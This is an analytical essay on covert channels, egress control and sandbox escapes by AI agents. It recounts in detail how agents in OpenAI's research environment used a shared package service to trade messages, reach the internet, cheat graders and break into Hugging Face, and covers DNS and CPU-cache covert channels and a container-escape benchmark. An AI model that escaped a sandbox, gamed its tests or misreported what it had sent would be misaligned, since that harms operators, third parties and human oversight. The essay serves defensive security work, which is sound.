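A limit on all outgoing traffic is wasteful because most of that traffic carries little information that the sender was free to choose. In *Quantifying Information Leaks in Outbound Web Traffic* (2009), Borders and Prakash proposed measuring the maximum amount of information that the traffic could leak.

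Borders and Prakash discount any part of a web request that an observer could have predicted. When a web page includes a picture, for instance, the browser's request for the picture follows from the page and gives an outsider almost no new information. Many other parts of a request repeat earlier requests or follow fixed technical rules. In real browsing traffic, they could discount 98.5% of the bytes they measured.

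An operator who limited only the unpredictable 1.5% of request data could set the limit about 67 times lower without interfering more with ordinary browsing. This would greatly help protect large files, but one megabyte of an agent's requests would still include 15 kilobytes of unpredictable data, enough to carry more than 450 keys. The unpredictable share would probably be higher for agents than for the people whose traffic Borders and Prakash measured, because agents write search queries and messages as well as following links.

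Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar idea to the text that AI models produce, in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025). They considered an attacker who controls a model's server and hides pieces of the model's weights in its answers to users. An AI company cannot simply block this channel, because the answers are its product.

One defence reruns requests on a trusted system and checks whether the model would have produced the same text. Rounding can vary between otherwise identical runs, so the checker has to tolerate small deviations, and an attacker can hide some data within that tolerance. On a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so stealing a given amount would take more than 200 times as long. The check wrongly flagged 0.01% of honest output.

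Suppose a company's models write a billion words a day, or about six gigabytes of text. An attacker who could replace all of it with pieces of the weights would need 167 days to steal a terabyte. If verification slowed the theft 200-fold, it would take about 91 years. The example is generous to the attacker, because users would complain if every answer turned into nonsense. Verification could therefore make a slow theft impractical without reducing the amount of text that customers receive.

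Rerunning a request to check the model's output is meant to catch an attacker who has interfered with that output, so it does not help when the model itself chooses to reveal something. If an agent writes a password into its report, the rerun may confirm that the report is genuine. The rerun would also need the same files and messages the agent had, which could include the text that persuaded it to reveal the password.

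### Passwords, conclusions and short commands

Small secrets are often worth more per bit than large ones. A fragment of a model's weights is close to useless, but a complete key may open everything it protects. Passwords that people choose can be even smaller. Identifying one password in a list of a million common ones takes only 20 bits, which would leak in 20 seconds at one bit per second, a rate that the Orange Book considered acceptable in most environments.

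Agents can also reduce how much data they need to send for some large secrets, because they can work out which part matters. A 50-page contract might contain 150,000 characters, which would take about six hours to send at 53 bits per second, but a 200-character summary of its most damaging clause would take 30 seconds. A limit based on the size of the files an agent can read may therefore give the operator much less time than it seems to.

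Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a weakness in the sandbox where ChatGPT ran code. The sandbox blocked direct connections to the internet but still allowed name lookups, which translate a website's name into a numerical address. The researchers found that these lookups could carry information into and out of the sandbox.

In one demonstration, Check Point Research built a customised version of ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor. A user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms. The researchers' server then received the patient's name and the model's medical assessment, without any warning to the user or request for approval. The researchers noted that an attacker using this method would not need whole documents, because the model could pick out the most valuable information.

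When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model assumed that its sandbox could not send data out, so it did not recognise the leak as an external transfer to resist or refer to the user. ChatGPT normally requires the user's approval before sending data to outside services, but the hole in the sandbox also disabled this safeguard.

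The researchers could also send short commands to the sandbox through the lookups and receive the results. Commands are a particular problem for egress limits because the harm they do does not depend on their length. An instruction to delete a folder is equally short whether the folder holds one file or a million. The damage depends on the permissions of the program that receives the command, so least privilege reduces this kind of harm more than any realistic bandwidth limit.

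Check Point Research reported the problem to OpenAI, which had already found it and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. In September, Check Point reported another covert channel in ChatGPT's sandbox, this one between accounts.

Supporters of enforced boundaries can fairly call the open name lookups an implementation flaw. The route is also a borderline covert channel, because name lookups are meant to carry information, but only the names of websites. Operators are likely to miss such routes when they think of a service as internal infrastructure rather than a connection to the outside. A gap in the filtering of name lookups also let one of OpenAI's models reach the internet in September 2026, as discussed below.

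Expiring credentials can make slow channels less useful. If a 256-bit credential is valid for 15 minutes, a channel that carries less than about 0.28 bits per second cannot deliver it in time. At one bit per second, the thief would receive it after about four minutes and have almost 11 minutes to use it. NVIDIA's advice to issue short-lived credentials for a single task therefore complements egress limits. But expiry does not protect secrets that stay valuable, such as a diagnosis or the lowest price that a company would accept.

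### Two virtual machines on one processor

Covert channels used to take a lot of preparation. Millen explained that an attacker had to plant one program to find sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly, while a second program ran at the same time to receive it. Both had to avoid setting off alarms in the system's records. Agents could make this easier, since they can search files and write their own software, and an operator may already be running many copies of the same model at once.

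In October 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had communicated across isolated tasks in tests of its training environment. 机器之心's *数千亿Token测安全，AI仍能“隔墙传话”！OpenAI前沿训练全面断网* (2026), a Chinese report on the tests, explains that the agents ran in separate virtual machines on the same physical computer, with no network connection between them and no shared writable file. Their task was to exchange test messages, and they did so through the processor that both machines shared.

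The result agrees with Lipner's warning about shared hardware. The route lay in the hardware beneath the software that separated the machines, so that software did not have to fail. The new finding is that AI agents could use such a route. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* notes that security researchers had already moved data between cloud virtual machines this way, and that network monitoring would not detect it.

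The agents had a lot of help, however. 机器之心 reports that most of the tests pointed them towards a particular channel or gave them a scheme for encoding messages. In another test, the agents received only a broad list of weaknesses and worked out the rest themselves. The researchers asked the agents to communicate in every test, so the results are evidence that they could do so, but not that they would do so unprompted.

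APPSO's *OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026) reports that some people criticised the test for giving the agents all the tools they needed, while others thought a security test should favour the attacker. The second view is more convincing for a test of a boundary. An operator who wants to know whether two machines can exchange information learns more from testing agents with help, because agents without it may not try. But such a test cannot show how often agents would communicate in ordinary work.

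The agents also used other shared resources, including storage and saved security certificates. Most of the channels were slow and hard to use, according to 机器之心. Slow channels would be a poor way to move model weights, but they could be enough for two agents to share a password or agree on a plan.

A channel between two sandboxes becomes dangerous when the sandboxes have different permissions. Suppose the wholesaler uses one agent to read its confidential price list and another to browse the web. Neither can leak the prices alone, because the first has no outside connection and the second has no access to the list. Each agent would satisfy Meta's Rule of Two. But if both run on the same processor, the first might pass a price to the second, which could send it to a competitor.

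APPSO reports that OpenAI says it has fixed the problems it found and now monitors for this type of communication. An operator could also run agents with different permissions on different physical computers. That would remove the shared processor, but the operator would have to buy more hardware and leave some of it idle. The computers might still share storage or other services.

### What attackers used against isolated networks

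Organisations sometimes air-gap especially sensitive systems, meaning they physically disconnect them from every other network. Researchers have shown that data can still cross an air gap through sound, light, heat or electromagnetic signals. Operators of agents would have a strong reason to worry about these channels first if attackers commonly used them.

The security company ESET (2021) compared all 17 malware toolkits then known to target air-gapped networks. The toolkits spanned 15 years, and four came to light in the first half of 2020. All were for espionage, and all used USB drives to move data in or out. SecurityWeek reports that ESET found no evidence of acoustic or electromagnetic channels in any of them.

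Later attacks fit the same pattern. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes a group called GoldenJackal, which also used USB drives and stole information from European governments' air-gapped systems at least three times.

Attackers had good reason to prefer USB drives. People who work with an isolated computer still need to bring files to it and take results away, so they often carry a USB drive across the gap. A drive can also move gigabytes at a time, while many covert channels would need days to send a single document. Like the name lookups in ChatGPT's sandbox, the drive was needed for ordinary work but could carry more than the operator intended.

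ESET could study only attacks that somebody had discovered, and malicious files on a USB drive are probably easier to find afterwards than a brief pattern of sound or processor activity. Attackers also had little need for more exotic methods while USB drives worked. Millen reported that the cryptographer Bob Morris, asked at a workshop whether anyone malicious had tried to exploit covert channels, answered only "Yes." His answer doesn't show how often this happens, but it is a reason not to dismiss the threat completely.

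The record still gives most operators reason to check ordinary routes first. ESET recommended measures such as removing or disabling USB ports, cleaning drives before use and preventing programs on them from running. An agent in a sandbox has no USB port, so the equivalent is to list every service the sandbox can contact, including those that only support the system, and work out what information each could carry. Covert channels through shared hardware deserve more attention where leaking even a few bits would do serious harm, or where the agents on either side of a boundary are skilled enough to build a channel.

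## Whether segmentation held in the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's research sandboxes relied on a supporting service that stored software packages. Between May and July 2026, agents used it to exchange messages, reach the internet and break into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. This incident is the best-documented sandbox escape so far, because both companies published accounts and outside researchers studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work.

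Nearly all the public information about which controls held comes from OpenAI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides independent evidence of what the agents did in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). But the investigation's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and METR's researchers had to rely on AI models to read most of the transcripts.

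### The intended design

OpenAI ran each agent in its own container and controlled the container's network connections separately. Some tasks allowed limited browsing through a web cache, which fetched pages under central controls. In the evaluations that led to the break-in, the agents had no direct internet access. OpenAI (2026) said in July that the agents could use the network only to install packages.

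The packages came from Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI hosted itself. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory could download it from the internet. OpenAI explains that this let agents install software without contacting public package sites themselves. The design was also supposed to isolate agents working on separate tasks from each other.

### From the first notes to the outage

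On 8 May, during training, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried to get the files through Artifactory. The attempt failed, but in the process the agent wrote a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file of protein data and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. Other agents began finding notes like this on 13 May, and a message board developed.

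OpenAI had given the agents a shared credential for installing packages. The agents used it to read and write the messages "without exploiting a vulnerability", according to OpenAI.

On 26 May, the agents exploited a weakness in Artifactory to make it send requests to internet addresses of their choice, relying partly on information from the message board. On the same day, agents in another workload reached the internet through the web cache, found six exposed Hugging Face user tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity was part of the later break-in.

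In June, OpenAI began training a research model to be especially persistent. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference. The model had access to Artifactory and could benefit from notes that earlier models had left. On 26 June, agents used another flaw to become administrators of Artifactory. They were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that tests whether a model can find and exploit software weaknesses.

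The next day, 27 June, a security tool raised an alert because something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym agents, which were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.

It continued until the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July and caused an outage. Responders then discovered that someone had gained administrator access. They took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and brought up a clean copy, which erased the message board. They also removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the functions that the agents had exploited. Evaluations resumed on 7 July.

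### The break-in at Hugging Face

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. Later that day they set up a new message board by creating folders whose names contained the messages. METR found that this required only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the main board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week.

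On 9 July, an agent took control of an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. This did not affect Modal's own platform, but the application gave the agents a base outside OpenAI's network. The next day, an agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the intrusion began in the system that processes datasets. On 11 July, an agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made one of the company's servers reveal production credentials. About 11 hours later, an agent was running its own commands on a server. Less than 13 hours after that, agents had administrator-level access across several clusters, or groups of connected servers. They ran code on 41 servers in total and downloaded four private code repositories.

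Roughly 700 agents took part. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for several hours joined the attack, which supports the earlier point that copies of one model can fail together. Most were copies of the persistent research model, and about 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol. Some agents refused to join because they considered the attack unethical.

Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, but the attack was already fading. Many agents, including its main coordinators, had stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not establish why. Hugging Face's defences were therefore only part of the reason the attack ended.

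When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it knew an AI system had carried it out but not which model. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. That day, agents gained administrator access to a cluster of OpenAI's research computers and read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool's sensors. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, which helped the companies realise that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

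### Transitive reach

OpenAI's network did not allow the agents to contact the internet directly. But it allowed them to contact Artifactory, and Artifactory could contact the internet. Suppose that *A* is the sandbox, *B* the package service and *C* an outside website, and that the rules are

*A → B: allowed*

*B → C: allowed*

*A → C: forbidden*

If *A* can get *B* to forward requests or data for it, *A* can reach *C* without breaking the third rule, which is called transitive reach. A device that checks each connection separately records the sandbox contacting the package service, then the package service contacting a website. Both connections are permitted, and neither record shows that an agent chose the website. Artifactory was a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler, because it used its own network access on behalf of an agent that had none.

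To find such routes, an operator can draw every permitted connection as an arrow and follow the arrows as far as they go. If *R* is the set of permitted connections, the set of all pairs joined by a chain of one or more arrows is its transitive closure, *R⁺*. If an agent might take over any system it can contact, the operator can rely on the network rules to separate *A* from *C* only when

*(A, C) is not in R⁺*

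Most company networks would fail this test, because nearly every system has some indirect connection to the internet. The test is most useful for finding the services in the middle of these connections, which need closer inspection. A service that forwards only a few fixed kinds of request is much safer than one that can fetch anything, but only as long as its software enforces that limit.

The same reasoning applies to contact between agents. If 1,200 sandboxes may each contact one service, the list of permitted connections has only 1,200 entries. But if the service lets its users see each other's activity, 719,400 pairs of agents (1,200 × 1,199 / 2) can exchange messages through it. None of these exchanges would violate a rule that forbids direct contact between sandboxes.

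Agents also used indirect routes outside OpenAI. Hugging Face rejected some of their requests as bot traffic because they came from an OpenAI server. The agents then worked through the Modal customer's application. Willison quotes Hugging Face describing the application as a "control, staging, and egress base for the entire campaign".

Hugging Face also had network protections around its source code. The agents stole a key to its virtual private network (VPN), which gives approved computers access to internal systems. The key was valid and the VPN could not detect that it was stolen, so the agents were able to enrol the computer running the Modal application. They then downloaded code that the protections would otherwise have kept from them.

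### What a fixed rule could have stopped

The steps fall into four groups: permitted functions used in unintended ways, software flaws, exposed credentials, and indirect routes through a shared service. Many steps belong to more than one group, but each group needs different rules.

The agents used permitted functions to start the message board in May and did not need to exploit a flaw, but a rule that did not inspect content could still have prevented much of it. Their job required them to download packages but not to upload files, so a download-only credential would have blocked the first notes.

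Read-only access to Artifactory might not have been enough, however, because the service keeps copies of what its users request and lets them see what others have fetched. METR reports that some agents left messages by requesting pages with invented names, which the service then stored. Even a read request can therefore leave something for another agent to find, which makes Artifactory a storage channel in Lampson's sense.

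OpenAI could have prevented this by giving each agent a separate copy of the service, or by using a store that staff filled in advance and agents could not change. Keirstead proposed a read-only store of this kind, as described earlier. Neither option requires anyone to judge what a message means. Limiting who may contact the service is not enough, because the operator also has to control what one user can leave there for another.

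Artifactory was a permitted destination, so a rule limiting where agents could connect would not have stopped them from exploiting its flaws. A separate firewall could have restricted where Artifactory itself could connect. OpenAI says that Artifactory had internet access only to download and install packages, but agents used it to reach arbitrary outside addresses. Allowing it to contact only the necessary package sites would have blocked many of those requests, whichever flaw the agents exploited. But the agents might still have found a way to misuse the permitted sites, as happened with Anthropic's own servers in the Cowork leak.

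Timely patching would have prevented at least one step, because the vulnerability that gave agents control of an underlying machine on 19 July was already public. But several of the flaws in Artifactory were unknown until the agents found them, so OpenAI could not have patched them in advance.

*Exposed credentials.* Hugging Face's access enforcement accepted the leaked user credentials because they were valid. It could not distinguish the owners from agents that had found the credentials online. Fixed rules could have made the credentials less useful, for example by making them expire quickly or work only from the owner's usual computers. Hugging Face and its users would have had to apply those rules, but OpenAI might have used an identity filter like the one Anthropic added to Cowork.

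To block indirect routes, the operator has to remove a link from the chain or restrict what can pass through it. OpenAI could cut the link between Artifactory and the internet. It had less influence over the Modal application, which a stranger had left open to the public.

Nearly every step therefore had a remedy that did not require inspecting content. This was not true of the wholesaler's agent that reveals a pricing memo in a permitted email, because no fact about identity or destination separates that harm from ordinary work. Software can check facts that distinguish installing a package from scanning a network. The incident is better evidence that operators fail to write all the rules they need than that such rules could not exist, although the rules are much easier to identify after an agent has done what they should forbid.

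### What the controls did refuse

The controls stopped the agents several times, and the agents usually got further by another route.

| Date | What the agents could not do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | Reach Google Drive, either directly or through Artifactory | Agents reached the internet through Artifactory 18 days later |
| 6 July | Reach outside addresses through the rebuilt Artifactory, in three attempts | Agents succeeded about 35 hours later |
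| 9 July | Connect directly to the internet after taking control of a sandbox's virtual machine | The agent went through Artifactory |
| 9 July | Become administrators of the rebuilt Artifactory | Agents succeeded on 13 July through another flaw |
| 10 July | Make some direct requests to Hugging Face | Agents used the Modal application |
| 11–13 July | Read wider information and secrets with one Hugging Face server's temporary credentials | Other agents used credentials with more access |

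The first refusal on 9 July is the most encouraging for supporters of enforced boundaries. OpenAI's outbound network controls rejected the agent's direct connection even though the agent had full administrative control inside the virtual machine, as the argument for placing controls outside the agent's reach predicts. The permitted connection to Artifactory remained open.

A refused connection can also be a warning. An ordinary package installation should not lead to an attempt to reach the internet from the machine underneath the sandbox. OpenAI's list of key events includes no alert between the outage in early July and 19 July, so the refusal apparently did not prompt anyone to intervene in time.

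The alerts that did come relied on fairly simple facts. One tool detected network scanning in June, and another alert followed the outage in July. Neither alert depended on analysing what the agents were trying to do. They gave OpenAI two chances to stop the activity before the break-in, the first two weeks ahead. The staff who responded had enough information to identify the source but did not recognise how serious the activity was. According to the retrospective test described earlier, monitoring the agents' reasoning would also have given a warning.

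### Tasks that nobody had solved

The agents worked so hard to find other routes partly because many of them had tasks they could not complete. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

The difference is larger than it may first appear. If a share *s* of the discussed tasks came from the 198 unsolved ones and the rest came from the other 700, the relative chance that an unsolved task came up was

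*(s / 198) / ((1 − s) / 700)*

With *s* at 0.93, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely as other tasks to appear on the board. This does not prove that difficulty alone led agents to seek help. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they spent more effort on reasoning, and a hard task gives an agent reason to keep working. But the notes in May also started with tasks that were missing a necessary file, so the same pattern appeared in very different work.

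OpenAI had not shown that all 198 tasks were impossible. According to METR, ExploitGym's developers estimate that roughly 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way. An agent given one of these targets could report failure, keep trying without success, or look for a way to cheat.

Many agents on the board chose to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks. However, they believed that a grader would also check how they got the answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this grading worked. OpenAI's version of the evaluation did not include this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

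An operator can therefore make escape attempts less frequent by removing broken tasks and rewarding agents for stopping when they cannot proceed. In a test after the incident, OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its ordinary products. However, these measures leave the route through Artifactory open.

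### A faulty service or a general problem

Some security specialists attribute the incident to a familiar engineering failure. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, points out that OpenAI isolated the agents but let them all share a component with network access. He calls this "just bad design" and says security engineers have dealt with similar sandbox problems for more than 30 years. On this reading, OpenAI needed a better package service and a network designed on the assumption that the service would fail.

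The number of flaws in Artifactory supports this view. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (Willison, 2026) notes that JFrog's release notes for a repaired version credit OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Some may have played no part in the incident, because OpenAI's models found them during the later review. Still, a large, complicated product with repeated flaws was a poor choice for the only opening in a boundary around agents trained to find vulnerabilities.

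JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) emphasises how quickly the companies fixed the problems, and says that OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. Fast repairs prevent other attackers from reusing a flaw, but here agents were back on the internet within two days of the rebuild and within about a day of the evaluations restarting.

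JFrog also concludes more broadly that operators must assume "any accessible resource will be found and used". This is close to the more pessimistic reading, in which permitted services are always routes around segmentation. The best evidence for that reading is the message board, which agents created with permissions they already had. After OpenAI erased it and removed the shared credential, they created another. In May, agents also used the web cache, which was meant for controlled browsing, to create a repository on an outside platform.

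Alspach (2026), in *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, reports that some experts now think tests of the most capable models may need networks with no outside connection. Such isolation would have removed the route to Hugging Face, but it would not by itself have prevented agents from leaving notes for each other inside OpenAI's network.

The incident suggests that a permitted service is a possible route until somebody has checked what it stores, what it forwards and who can observe the result. It does not show that every such service is one. The board depended on a service that stored users' requests and let other users read them. A package store with fixed contents would offer much less room for messages, and without an outside connection it could not forward requests to the internet.

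The incident also cannot show how likely an ordinary office agent is to escape. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in parallel on hacking tasks, with some safeguards deliberately disabled. JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events used 3 million GPU hours, or one AI chip running for more than 340 years. Few companies would give their agents so many attempts. But once agents have found a route, others can use it with much less computing, as they did by sharing instructions on the board.

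### The response and the new network layers

On 20 July, OpenAI disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. It blocked ExploitGym, initially denied all outbound network access to the affected research workloads and eventually removed Artifactory from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the research model that drove the attack. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August.

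Hugging Face detected the intrusion with the help of language models that sorted through security alerts, then used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Commercial AI services had refused to process the attack data because their safeguards could not distinguish the investigators from attackers, so Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own computers. The company closed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the affected credentials. The break-in had spread over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

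Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August as part of an investigation into the incident, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI's new design bars high-risk workloads from reaching the internet, directly or through another system, apart from a controlled cache for tasks that need it. The workloads must run in virtual machines, with one layer of network isolation around the sandbox and another around the wider cluster. Independent firewalls enforce the restrictions, and further controls are meant to prevent a compromised workload or service from changing its own network boundary. OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services the sandboxes share, and adding alerts for attempts to get around the restrictions.

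These changes address the main weakness, because a separate firewall should still stop an agent that takes over a package service from reaching arbitrary websites. The exception for cached internet access needs particular care, since the web cache was one of the routes agents used in May. Its safety depends on which sites the cache may contact and whether agents can send data out through it or leave messages in it. Other supporting services can also create gaps, as name lookups did in September, after OpenAI had begun introducing the new controls.

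## Whether other sandboxes held in incidents and tests

The Hugging Face break-in was not an isolated case. In 2026, agents also got past restrictions during OpenAI's ordinary research, in one of its training runs and in evaluations by two outside testers. Some of these agents tried to get out although nobody had asked them to. Others had orders to attack a simulated target and reached real systems, and in a few experiments the researchers told the agent to escape. The difference matters because

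*P(escape) = P(the agent tries) × P(it succeeds | it tries)*

The risk of escape depends on how likely an agent is to try and how likely an attempt is to succeed. An experiment that orders an agent to escape mainly measures the second. An unprompted escape shows that both are above zero, but estimating either one also requires counting the sessions in which nothing happened.

### The September name-lookup incident

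In a training exercise on 20 September, an OpenAI research model was trying to find information about a person. DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) explains that the model found it could communicate with an outside chatbot through a misconfigured filter on name lookups. This gave it limited internet access, which its training environment was supposed to prevent.

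OpenAI's monitoring detected the activity within 15 minutes, but the system that should have automatically ended the run failed, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). The model kept running for about two and a half hours, counted from the first connection in DIGIT's account and from the alert in Forkast's. OpenAI then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, its second such pause in three months. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

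That is true of the boundary and the shutdown system, but detection had improved greatly. In the summer, agents had used their message board for weeks before OpenAI understood what was happening. Stopping the run was now the slowest step. Two and a half hours is a long time for a capable agent. In the UK government test described below, the fastest takeover of a simulated company network took just over five hours. OpenAI's newer mechanism can halt a model within 35 seconds of an order, which would shorten this delay if it works when needed.

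### Escapes during ordinary work

The long-running OpenAI model that published its results on GitHub did little damage, but its case shows that a brief failure of egress control can have permanent effects. The model had found a better way to train a small language model, the goal of a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, which would not have recovered customers' data if the submission had contained any. Other contestants had already read it, and six successive record-setting entries cited it. When another company tested Claude Opus 4.7 on the same contest, that model also picked up the method and credited the source.

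The conflict between the contest's rules and the user's instructions was part of the cause. OpenAI also found that its models became worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Training them to remember better kept them aligned for longer, which should reduce escape attempts but does not strengthen the sandbox.

A broken tool can also lead an agent to try to get around its sandbox. *OpenAI Model Wrote Its Own Network Code to Get Around Sandbox Restrictions* (Kovacs, 2026) describes an internal model whose sandbox proxy, the service that relays its network traffic, had failed. The model wrote its own network code and probed Amazon's cloud services as it tried to reach the internet. An employee would more likely have reported the fault. The message board in the Hugging Face incident also began with tasks that lacked a necessary file, so operators should probably expect more attempts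 when a supporting service fails. Pausing the agents until someone repairs the service would be a simple precaution.

### Tests that reached real systems

In August, OpenAI (2026) published an account of two incidents at organisations that test its models. Both involved hacking exercises in which the agents had permission to attack only a simulated target.

The first tester, a company called Irregular, told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected the test environment to the internet. The fictional target in one exercise happened to share its name with a real domain. A model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI thinks the model mistook the site for part of the exercise. Irregular found no effects beyond the site's own data, paused the evaluations and notified those affected.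 It also reported related incidents with other companies' models in the same environment.

Good judgement would have been little protection, because the agent had false information about where it was and took attacking the site to be its assignment. A working network boundary would have stopped the attack whatever information the agent had, which illustrates the case for enforcing boundaries outside the model.

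The second tester, the UK's AI Security Institute, had turned internet access on deliberately so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its instructions listed the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but did not explain how the agents could use the internet. The institute later identified 19 events in which agents went beyond the exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two:

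- It used an access token that another company's agent had left in public, and opened accounts with outside network providers.
- It made a server inside the test environment reachable from the internet. The server held attack code meant for the simulated network, but the arrangement did not work, and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

Another company's models caused the other 17. OpenAI does not name the company, but Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it was investigating the incident. It also reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both said the previous month that their models had hacked real organisations and websites during standard pre-release tests.

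The evaluation began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and the institute contained the activity within about an hour. The volume of data was a useful signal because the agents' work, unlike Edward Snowden's job, gave them no routine reason to move so much.

No network control had malfunctioned. The institute meant the internet connection for downloading tools, but nothing in the network limited it to that use. An allow-list of download sites would have blocked much of what the agents did, but not necessarily all of it, because an agent allowed to download tools from GitHub could also misuse accounts there. The institute's researchers were unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. If it never did, teaching it to respect other people's systems would not have been enough.

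### When researchers told models to escape

In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of Claude Mythos had escaped from a sandbox after being told to. Fortune (2026) reports that the sandbox was disconnected from the internet, yet the model emailed a researcher about its success. The isolation therefore cannot have been complete. Unlike the publication on GitHub, this case is not evidence that the model would have tried to leave without being told.

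The container-escape benchmark by Marchand and colleagues measures this ability in more detail. Its 18 tasks involve weaknesses in the software that manages groups of containers (four tasks), the software that runs them (eight) or the kernel they share with the host (six). An expert rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two other experts checked the ratings. An agent succeeded if it read a secret file outside the container. Each model had five attempts at each task.

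In the first round, the large models did well on tasks at difficulties 1 and 2, which should take a professional less than half an hour. Many of these tasks involved common configuration mistakes, such as giving a container too many privileges. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts at difficulty 3 and never at difficulties 4 or 5. Within about two months, Marchand and colleagues had to add results for newer models.

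| Model | Token limit per attempt | Successful attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

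The last four percentages are calculated from the failure counts that Marchand and colleagues report, assuming each model made all 90 attempts. Their update also gives Opus 4.5 a slightly higher rate, the 56% mentioned earlier. Mythos Preview escaped in every attempt except those in which the sandbox crashed.

The newer models' larger token limits probably helped, because success in the first round rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens. Many of those early attempts cost only about a dollar. An operator therefore cannot treat a 40% success rate as 60% protection if an agent can try again cheaply. Five independent attempts at that rate would succeed at least once with a probability of

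*1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92*

The true figure may be lower. A model could also average 40% by always solving two tasks in five and never solving the others, and more attempts would then not improve its results.

Even when the instructions are explicit, test results depend partly on how hard the agent tries. GPT-5.2 did much worse than the older GPT-5, but it gave up early in 92% of its failed attempts, while Opus 4.5 always continued until it ran out of tokens. Some of GPT-5.2's failures may reflect reluctance, and a version trained to be more persistent might escape the sandbox more often.

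Because the researchers planted a weakness in each container, the benchmark measures what happens once a weakness exists, not how often agents would escape from containers in general. Telling Opus 4.5 which weakness was present roughly doubled its success on hard tasks, so finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty. Marchand and colleagues advise developers to treat an ordinary Docker container as insufficient. They cite guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that a hypervisor should be the minimum, with further restrictions inside it.

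### OpenAI's October tests

OpenAI tested boundaries of this stronger type in October, after the name-lookup incident. It had rebuilt its research environment to work offline and then had teams of its most capable agents attack it. The agents used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to reach the live internet, cross internal security boundaries or communicate between isolated tasks.

According to DIGIT, agents in several experiments combined software flaws to escape from lightweight virtual machines and run code on the host computers. The agents also found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave the environment limited internet access, and weaknesses in authentication, logging and monitoring services. Weaknesses in logging and monitoring are especially serious because operators rely on these services to detect an escape.

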